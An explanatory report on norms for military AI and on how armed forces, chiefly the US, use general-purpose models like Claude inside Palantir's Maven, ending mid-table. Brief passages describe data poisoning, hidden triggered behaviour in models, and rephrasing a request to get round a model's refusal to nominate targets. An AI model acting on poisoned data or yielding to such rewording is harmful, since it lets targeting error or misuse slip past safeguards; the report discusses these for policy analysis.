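# Military AI norms and general-purpose frontier models

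## What are the existing norms for military AI?

Norms for military AI are the laws, national policies and political declarations that govern how armed forces develop and use artificial intelligence. No treaty specifically covers military AI, but the law of armed conflict applies to it as it does to every other means of fighting. Since 2012, governments have added internal directives, voluntary declarations and United Nations (UN) General Assembly resolutions, and have held a long series of talks in Geneva about weapons that select their own targets. More recently, armed forces have begun to use the large language models that companies sell to offices and households. Whether the norms fit these models depends first on what the norms contain, whom they address and how binding they are.

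### Basic terms

A general-purpose model is an AI model that was not trained for any single task and has many uses. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and can summarise reports, translate, write software or answer questions. Frontier models, such as Claude from the US company Anthropic, are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it.

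An agent is a language model with tools and a goal that plans and carries out several steps without an instruction for each. If a supply convoy is delayed, a plain language model might answer a question about the delay, while an agent could query the logistics database, work out another route and send the new orders.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the US government has called the Department of War since September 2025) uses almost the same definition, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross in its advocacy paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. States have never agreed on a common definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the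 US Congress. These weapons do not depend on recent AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives as an arguable early case the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon runs any frontier model inside such a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

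A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends military decisions but does not itself apply force. It may merge sensor data into one map, rank possible targets or compare plans of attack. A person then decides what to do with the result.

### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, has the firmest legal force of all these norms. Most of it comes from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols of 1977 and customary law. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying their targets. These duties apply regardless of the tools the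 attacker uses.

None of these rules mentions AI or explicitly requires a human to approve each strike. But Additional Protocol I places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and many lawyers conclude that the law presupposes human decision-makers. Governments disagree about whether existing law is enough. At the Geneva talks, Russia has argued that it already governs autonomous weapons, while most participating governments have replied that it was not designed for automated targeting, according to a November 2026 report by the legal news service Jurist.

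Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and India have not, although the Pentagon reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules. Each state conducts its own review. No outside body inspects the outcome, and the protocol does not require states to publish it.

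Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, which is seldom in doubt for a missile. Software is harder to review because lawyers disagree over whether a program that only recommends targets counts as a "means or method of warfare". A government that thinks such a program doesn't count can skip the review.

### The American directive

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which specialists cite as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. It is an internal order that binds only the US armed services and defence agencies, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

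The central requirement of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy does not prohibit developing or using fully autonomous weapons, nor does it require a person to control each weapon manually, though press reports often say it does one or the other. "Human judgment" here means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

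The operative phrase therefore sets no minimum that an outsider could measure, but the procedure around it is much more exact. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the services field it. Developers must show through realistic testing that the weapon works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets become substantially different from those the officials approved.

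Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, do not need the senior review, and neither do certain supervised defences against incoming attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, though a law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress of any waiver.

For language models, the limits of the directive's scope matter more than these exceptions. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or "systems that are not weapon systems". A program that drafts a target list for a staff officer is not covered under that wording, unless someone decides that it is part of a weapon. The sections on scope and policy do not mention language models or agents. According to Just Security, it is unclear where agents that plan and carry out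 multi-step actions for commanders would fall under the Pentagon's definitions.

The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which date from 2020. Under the reliability principle, AI capabilities "will have explicit, well-defined uses", and the Pentagon is to test them within those uses for as long as they are in service. Under the governability principle, operators must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

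The directive may soon change, or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 wording is the latest that can be quoted with confidence. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

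Congress may also set some of these rules itself rather than leave them to the Pentagon. The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A statute would be harder to loosen than a directive, but this one would keep the directive's flexible word "appropriate".

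### Political commitments

The joint declarations that states have made are broader than the American directive, since they cover military AI in general, but they are less binding. The US State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 9 November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service. It has no legal force. Endorsing states commit, among other things, to keep military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", to give it well-defined uses and to test it for those uses. These commitments closely resemble the Pentagon's own principles.

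Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a separate series of summits. Governments lead it, but companies, academics and civil society groups also take part, and its documents are addressed to them too. The 2023 summit in The Hague produced a general Call to Action, the 2024 summit in Seoul produced a Blueprint for Action, and the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, produced the Pathways to Action. All three documents are invitations and can't be enforced.

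The REAIM Blueprint, published as *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), acknowledges a need for appropriate human involvement, including "measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". Its endorsers add that responsibility can never pass to machines. The list of applications that deserve particular attention includes decision-support systems for combat operations, as well as weapons, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The Blueprint also addresses human control over decisions on nuclear weapons.

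The 2026 text, the REAIM Pathways, is longer and more practical. Its paragraph 12 is the provision in these documents most relevant to using language models in a headquarters. It provides that decision-support systems that use AI "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The appropriate level of human involvement depends on the operational context, the function, the system's technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. The mention of fatigue is welcome, since a tired officer may approve whatever the screen shows. But the Pathways do not repeat the Blueprint's phrase "human judgement and control". Paragraph 12 uses "judgement" without "control", which appears in the Pathways only in a warning about losing it and in a mention of clear chains of command and control.

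Paragraph 11 of the Pathways urges states to anticipate "fast capability advances that may outpace assurance methods" (the methods used to show that a system is reliable and secure). It gives artificial general intelligence and even hypothetical superintelligence as examples. The Pathways also names narrow military software, but neither it nor the Blueprint mentions language models or agents, although commercial models came into military use between the two summits.

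Support has also declined where it matters most, among the two states with the largest AI industries. The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 Call to Action, but only the United States endorsed the 2024 Blueprint. Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers of the 2026 text, the most detailed of the REAIM texts. Neither country is among them, and Russia, India and Israel are also missing. The endorsers are still a significant group, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Pakistan and Ukraine.

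The UN General Assembly has adopted two resolutions, 79/239 and 80/58, on AI in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security. In the first, adopted in December 2024, it affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views. The resolutions address every member state but are only recommendations. They keep the topic on the agenda and show diplomats which positions have majority support, but have little immediate effect on procurement offices. Civilian AI summits have mostly left military use aside.

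### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Only one forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, is working towards a possible treaty, and its scope is limited to weapons. The convention is a framework agreement to which states attach protocols on particular arms, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began there in 2014 and became a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. From 2023, the group had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), meaning the content of an agreement, while leaving open whether it would be legally binding.

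Their draft is known as the rolling text. ThePrint reported that the version under discussion in March 2026 required "context appropriate human judgment and control" for systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The phrase combines "judgment", the American term, with "control", the term that the Red Cross committee and many campaigners prefer, and makes both depend on context.

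Pressure for a treaty grew while the experts worked. In 2025, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". That year, 42 states also said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. In August 2026 the ICRC judged the draft elements a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating binding rules. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

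That left the decision to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections. Jurist reported that the parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and that they will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss presidency called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross committee regretted it, and Stop Killer Robots, which had counted 98 states as supporting or open to a binding instrument, criticised the mandate as diluted.

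The experts have moved from listing elements to drafting an instrument. But a binding rule on autonomous weapons is now unlikely before 2029, and states would still have to ratify it. The rule would apply to weapons that select and engage targets, so it would not cover a language model that helps military staff choose targets.

### An identifiable system with a known function

The texts differ in how binding they are, but they all assume an identifiable military system whose function its makers and users know in advance. Article 36 covers a new weapon and its expected use. Directive 3000.09 has officials approve a particular weapon for its intended missions and targets. The Pathways call for testers to associate systems with "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". The Geneva draft starts from a machine that identifies, selects and engages targets.

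Some critics would define that system more broadly. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would cover much of the software that Directive 3000.09 now leaves out, but it would still require identifying a military system and stating what it does. A general-purpose model has no single function, and a headquarters may compare plans of attack with the same version that a bank uses to draft letters.

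## What do armed forces use general-purpose models for?

Armed forces use general-purpose models mostly for reading, writing and summarising. They also use the models to plan operations, run computer networks and develop targets, and they are experimenting with models that pass orders to drones. The evidence is weaker for work closer to the use of force. Officials readily describe paperwork projects, but much of what is publicly known about targeting comes from contractors' demonstrations and unnamed sources. Most of the detailed evidence is American.

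### Office work, intelligence, planning and cyber operations

The most routine use is office work. The Pentagon has set up a portal, GenAI.mil, to give its three million staff access to commercial models. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot that will use AI to manage how it classifies and declassifies information. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the army's Project ARIA, which covers agents for budgeting and AI tools for supply chains. These official announcements are firm evidence that the projects exist, but they don't show how well the tools work.

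Logistics is closer to the fighting. During the war with Iran, technical experts worked alongside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies around the world, and prototyped dozens of apps, some of them AI bots. The evidence is good because *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) draws on an interview with the command's chief digital and AI officer, although the apps it describes were prototypes.

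Intelligence staff use language models to get through more material than they could read themselves. MIT Technology Review reported in April 2025 that US Marines in the Pacific had used generative AI to translate and summarise foreign news. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the model's uses, but gave no examples. Amodei was in a position to know, though he was then in a contract dispute with the Pentagon and had reason to stress how useful Claude was.

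The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes a planning experiment in July 2026, in which military and industry teams spent two weeks in Las Vegas building tools that recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action. Such tools do not necessarily contain a language model.

The clearest case in cyber operations is defensive. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a task force at US Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, with roles such as network analyst. Mapping out a team comes before fielding it. Amodei did not specify whether his "cyber operations" include attacks as well as defence.

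### How a language model fits into Maven

Target development means finding possible targets, identifying them and deciding which matter most. The best-documented system for it is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme for analysing drone video that Google left in 2018 after its employees protested. All the US regional commands use Maven, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In September 2026, a senior official said it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

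The process begins with data. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The inputs include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Computer-vision models trained for this one task search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels.

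The language model is used after that, through a Palantir software layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects it to Maven's data and tools. An analyst can type a question in ordinary English, such as what enemy forces are doing in an area, and get a written answer with proposed courses of action. A former Maven technology chief said that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. Other functions let users analyse uploaded documents or build their own assistants.

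The operator sees all this on a single map. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the operator selects a detected target and compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for each aircraft or other weapon that could hit it. An algorithm can rank them. The operator then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

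A real campaign involves more people than the demonstration did. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, a specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for each unit. Maven speeds up several of these stages. It may also automate what happens after a person approves a target. Palantir representatives indicated that the software can then connect the sensor to the weapon, according to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (2026).

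CSIS relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents and on demonstrations, including one from 2023 that showed planned functions, so its account is better evidence of what Maven can do than of what officers do with it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigour, but its figures measure only speed and staffing, not how often the targets were correct. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. An unnamed official credited language models with a fivefold increase in speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

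### Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the military used Claude during the raid itself, not only to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said the military used the model through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Anthropic would not comment on specific operations. The use is plausible, since two news organisations reported it, but Claude may only have summarised documents.

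More is on record about the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in a March video that AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he did not name the tools. In September the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026) gave a similar total of over 13,500 strikes, without mentioning AI.

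Claims about Claude's part in targeting come from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (as cited in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The Washington Post's unnamed sources said that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Post linked the technology to the 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours (as cited in The News, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*).

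Defense One describes a smaller role for Claude, as an interface that helps Maven's other parts work together but does not itself recommend targets. It also notes that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model. The two accounts may be compatible, since the Post's sources described what Maven and Claude did together. Even as an interface, a model that summarises a long list of detections can affect which ones an officer looks at first.

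Claude was almost certainly running inside Maven when the war began. According to CSIS, Anthropic had supplied Maven's language models until then, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, said publicly that the department had depended on one AI vendor. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude as part of the contract dispute hours before the strikes, but removing it would take months.

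Officials have consistently said that humans decide what to strike. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said in the March video. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April he said that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. No public evidence shows that a language model ordered a strike. But these statements concern only the final decision. Stanley's figures work out at about 340 targets a day, and neither he nor Cooper said how long officers spent on each one or how often they rejected a suggestion.

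Outsiders have little chance of finding out what armed forces use general-purpose models for. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) argues that secrecy removes the checks that expose failures in civilian AI. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but the data needed to assess a targeting system are classified. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office has published less since the government renamed it in November 2026, and that experts have urged it to share more.

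### Agents and drones

The Pentagon now wants agents as well as chatbots. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 set up seven "pace-setting projects", two of them explicitly about agents (Department of War, 2026). Agent Network is for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Enterprise Agents is for office work. The other five include GenAI.mil and Ender's Foundry, which is for simulations. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours, while Project Grant has the vaguer aim of making deterrence more dynamic. Swarm Forge develops tactics for fighting with and against drone swarms, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

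The strategy calls for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. It also treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as intended.

The US Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026 with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to the department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The announcement adds that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This is an official description of a new product, and no results are public yet. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes an unnamed intelligence security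 official from outside the project, who was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents but said that keeping track of how each one performs was a major challenge.

Thunderforge, a planning programme, predates the strategy. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced a prototype contract for it with Scale AI in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The programme is meant to use AI agents to help staff draft, compare and simulate plans, first at the commands for the Pacific and Europe. It is well documented, but there is no public information on how much planners rely on it.

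The evidence is thinnest for using models to task drones. Boulanin (2025) explains in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* how a language model could turn a spoken order into a plan and then into computer code that a robot can execute. The model could misread the order and make the weapon do something the commander did not intend. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that lets commanders direct groups of drones in plain language. The offer is good evidence of demand, but there is no publicly confirmed case of such software being used in combat.

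### Other armed forces

NATO has its own version of Maven, the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting, according to *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. When NATO announced the purchase in April 2025, it listed large language models among the system's applications. In March 2026 a NATO admiral said the alliance was rolling Maven out across its commands, according to Rozouvan's *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (2026). The adoption is official, but it is much less clear what NATO staff ask the language models to do.

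*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ukrainian forces used Palantir software to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, notably in the liberation of Kherson. This is a weak example of military use of general-purpose models, because Kherson was liberated in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and nothing indicates that a language model was involved. The same survey mentions Chinese university researchers who used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations.

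### Uses outside the norms on weapons

Most of these uses come before a weapon selects or engages a target, so Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva talks do not cover them. They still affect the use of force: intelligence summaries influence what commanders believe about the enemy, planning tools influence which options they consider, and logistics software helps determine how long a campaign can last.

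A strike on the first day of the Iran war shows how much can depend on such preparatory work. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students, and that investigators found the United States responsible. The building was once part of a neighbouring military base but was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016, a change that US military intelligence apparently missed. Defense One infers that Maven let targeting run faster than staff could check the data. That may be right, but an outdated record could have misled a slower staff too, and no public finding links Claude to the choice of target. The legal duty to verify targets still applied, but the directive's testing and senior reviews cover only weapons, not the database where the mistake apparently lay.

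## Should a norm attach to the model, the system or the use?

A norm for military AI can attach to the model, the system or the use. A norm on the model sets conditions on how a developer trains it, what it can do or who may obtain it. A norm on the system covers the assembled product, which consists of the model, its data, its interface and any weapon connected to it. A norm on the use covers what people do with the product, whoever built it. The choice matters little for a missile, which has one purpose, but for a general-purpose model it determines who must comply, what an inspector could examine and when.

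Suppose an army licenses one language model for four uses. A supply clerk uses it to draft a memo asking for truck tyres. An intelligence analyst has it summarise intercepted phone calls. A targeting cell gives it sensor reports and asks it to nominate targets. A drone unit has it turn an officer's order into instructions for armed drones. The weights are identical in all four uses, and only the prompt, data and connected tools differ.

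### Conditions on the model

A norm on the model would apply to developers, who would be checked before training or release. Inspectors could examine the computing power used, the training data and the safety test results. A practical advantage is that a regulator would have few companies to watch, because training a frontier model is so expensive. The best-known attempt, a US executive order of October 2023, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

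Such a threshold measures the size of a training run, which is a poor guide to how an army uses the model. According to *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024), almost no model passed it in 2024, so the military uses already under way fell outside it. A lower threshold would cover more models but still wouldn't distinguish between their uses. In the example, a condition on the model catches all four uses or none. Banning the model to stop its use in the targeting cell would also stop the tyre memo, while approving it would allow all four uses.

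A developer could instead train the model to refuse requests for targets. That would work only if the cell asked for targets directly, because asking which buildings armed men visit most often might produce much the same list. The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* also points out that a model that refuses a direct question may behave differently inside software that rewrites its inputs and filters its outputs.

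### Telling civilian from military uses

Rules on the model also face the problem of recognizing which models are military. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper written at OpenAI, treats this as a question of stability between states. If a government cannot tell a rival's civilian AI from its military AI, it may be unable to judge how threatened it is, assume the worst and respond in kind. Hickey uses a term from arms control research, distinguishability, for how easily other states can separate a technology's civilian uses from its military ones.

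General-purpose models lower distinguishability because converting them is cheap. A model built for customer support can be repurposed for intelligence analysis. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small specialised data set, costs far less than the original training, so it is hard to predict how a model will eventually be used, even if it was trained for civilian purposes.

Hickey rates distinguishability at each stage of development. It is low for training data, very low for algorithms and low to medium for computing power, and it falls further as models become more general. It is medium for the software built around a model and high for military hardware. These ratings are one author's judgements and nobody has measured them, but the order is plausible, since an outsider can recognise a missile launcher but cannot tell what a model is for from its weights. Hickey's example is Aegis,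 an American missile defence system that could stop short- and medium-range missiles but not longer-range ones. The United States could therefore show Russia that it was worried about Iran by deploying Aegis. A system that adapted to other kinds of missile would send a weaker signal.

Hickey therefore prefers limits on weapons platforms to limits on models. The precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could count missiles and check serial numbers. Confirming which model a weapon runs would be much harder, as Hickey concedes, because its owner can easily change the software. A limit on platforms would apply to only one of the four uses in the example, the drones.

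Events since 2024 support the diagnosis but make the remedy less workable. Hickey wrote that armed forces had integrated general-purpose models only to a very limited extent, so civilian advances brought small military gains. Claude's use in Maven shows how much that has changed. But Maven is headquarters software, so a remedy based on counting platforms would not cover it.

### The case for separate military models

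A state could restore the difference by giving its armed forces their own models. *Mind the Gap* raised this option for reasons of privacy and security. Two of its authors worked at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and the third, Meredith Whittaker, at the messaging organisation Signal. They complained that policy debate had focused on whether AI could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and had neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armed forces were using AI.

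Their privacy argument is that a model may pass personal information from its training data to anyone who can query it, including an adversary. Developers train commercial models partly on personal information that they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. Information that helps a company aim advertisements can also help an army find people. Withholding the weights gives limited protection, because attackers can recover some training data from a model's answers alone. Methods for making a model "unlearn" a person's data can even expose that data to reconstruction.

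The security argument is that an adversary could compromise the model. Anyone can publish web pages, so an attacker can plant misleading material where developers are likely to collect it. A model can also carry hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Hostile or careless people who rate a model's answers during training can degrade it too. Military and safety-critical engineering normally requires traceability, a record of every component and where it came from. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models cannot meet this requirement, because nobody can trace all the data and labour behind them. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use.

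The privacy argument is the weaker of the two. The paper's main examples of personal data in targeting are Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy?, which Israel used in Gaza, and the paper acknowledges that none is a general-purpose model. It documents no case in which personal data that a commercial model retained from training put someone on a target list. An army with intercepted calls can give the model better information than the model retains from training. The security argument doesn't depend on finding such a case, because a planted flaw would matter even if the model had never been trained on personal data.

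They ask governments to assess whether exclusively military models would be feasible, more accurate and better at protecting intelligence, which is also more cautious than calling for separation. They warn that such models would still make mistakes and could still leak data through their answers. In the example, the army might keep the commercial model for tyre memos and move the other three tasks to a military one. That would improve security, but it would not limit how the military model summarised calls, nominated targets and tasked drones.

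The argument has since gained support among researchers but lost influence in procurement. In 2025, Boulanin repeated the concern about internet training data in relation to weapon systems. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf was still arguing in September 2026 that military AI is much less reliable than its marketing suggests. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, however, finds preliminary evidence that openly released models could help the Pentagon with cybersecurity and widen its choice of suppliers. The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding newly released models leaves little time to develop a separate line of military models.

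### Checks on the assembled system

A norm on the system puts the duty on the armed force that buys or assembles the product and, through contracts, on its suppliers. Inspectors check the system before fielding and again after significant changes. They can examine much more than a set of weights. They can load realistic data, watch officers use the interface and count the errors the officers miss.

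There is a strong case for testing the whole system. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that evaluations of AI used in targeting should cover the model, data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work together. A model that does well on a fixed test may do badly when officers have seconds to judge each output. Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey also report that developers' safety tests do not cover the law of war or military decision support. The Pentagon says that new tools, including an assistant called AskSage, cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an army exercise. That figure measures only speed, and a system test would also have to establish how often the validated information was right.

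Drawing the boundary of the system is harder. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes two criteria for extra oversight. The system must depend on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings, and the machine learning must contribute to decisions or advice on using lethal force. A system that meets both criteria is covered even if a human supervises it. These criteria are much better than definitions that start from full autonomy, because they also cover software that only advises.

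Lawyers use a similar test to decide what counts as a "means of warfare" and so needs review under Article 36. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, includes equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability even if it is not itself a weapon. Software that supplies targeting information qualifies, but software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so software needs review there only if it is an integral part of a weapon. Buchan thinks every part of Israel's Iron Dome meets this test, because an unbroken chain runs from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. That chain is broken when a language model gives a staff officer a list of targets.

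The boundary also fails when nobody has built a system. An analyst can paste sensor reports into an ordinary office chatbot and ask which site to strike first. If the army bought the chatbot as a writing aid, no procurement official will have reviewed it as a targeting product. A new category of software does not help when the user creates the targeting function by typing a request.

### Law that follows the use

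Supporters of norms on use reply that existing law covers every tool. Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, calls this view "largely correct": AI is a tool, and the law that governs it depends on how people use it. Such law needs no definition of AI, does not go out of date when a new model appears, and also covers the analyst who uses the office chatbot.

A norm on use binds the state and its commanders when they plan and decide, but outsiders can usually check compliance only afterwards, from orders, logs and the damage on the ground. Rosen sees several gaps. A weapon can use AI without looking any different, so an observer may never learn that a model was involved. The 2023 Political Declaration asks states to apply its principles to their military organisations, which leaves out a civilian agency such as the CIA even if it picks targets for a military strike.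 And much intelligence work takes place outside armed conflict, where human rights law is more relevant than the law of armed conflict.

This kind of norm largely does not cover developers. Sari and Evans note in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that industry is not bound to make its products comply with that law. Developers therefore have no direct duty under it, even though they know the most about a model's faults and those faults may lead others to break it.

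Norms on use also tend to apply to one attack at a time, while a model can repeat the same error across many. If a model mistakes every lorry with a roof rack for a rocket launcher, a hundred officers could each make one decision that looked reasonable, and an inquiry into any single strike might miss the fault. For this reason, Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law.

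Yet testing the system cannot replace rules on its use. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed an Article 36 review. It attributes the problem less to their design than to how Israel used them, especially the speed and volume of targeting. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target.

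Applied to the four uses, the norms give these results:

| Use | Norm on the model | Norm on the system | Norm on the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a supply memo | Caught only if the rule covers the model everywhere | Not caught | Barely touched by the law of armed conflict |
| Summarising intercepted calls | Same | Caught if the summaries feed targeting | Privacy and human rights law may apply; so does the duty to verify targets if an attack relies on the summary |
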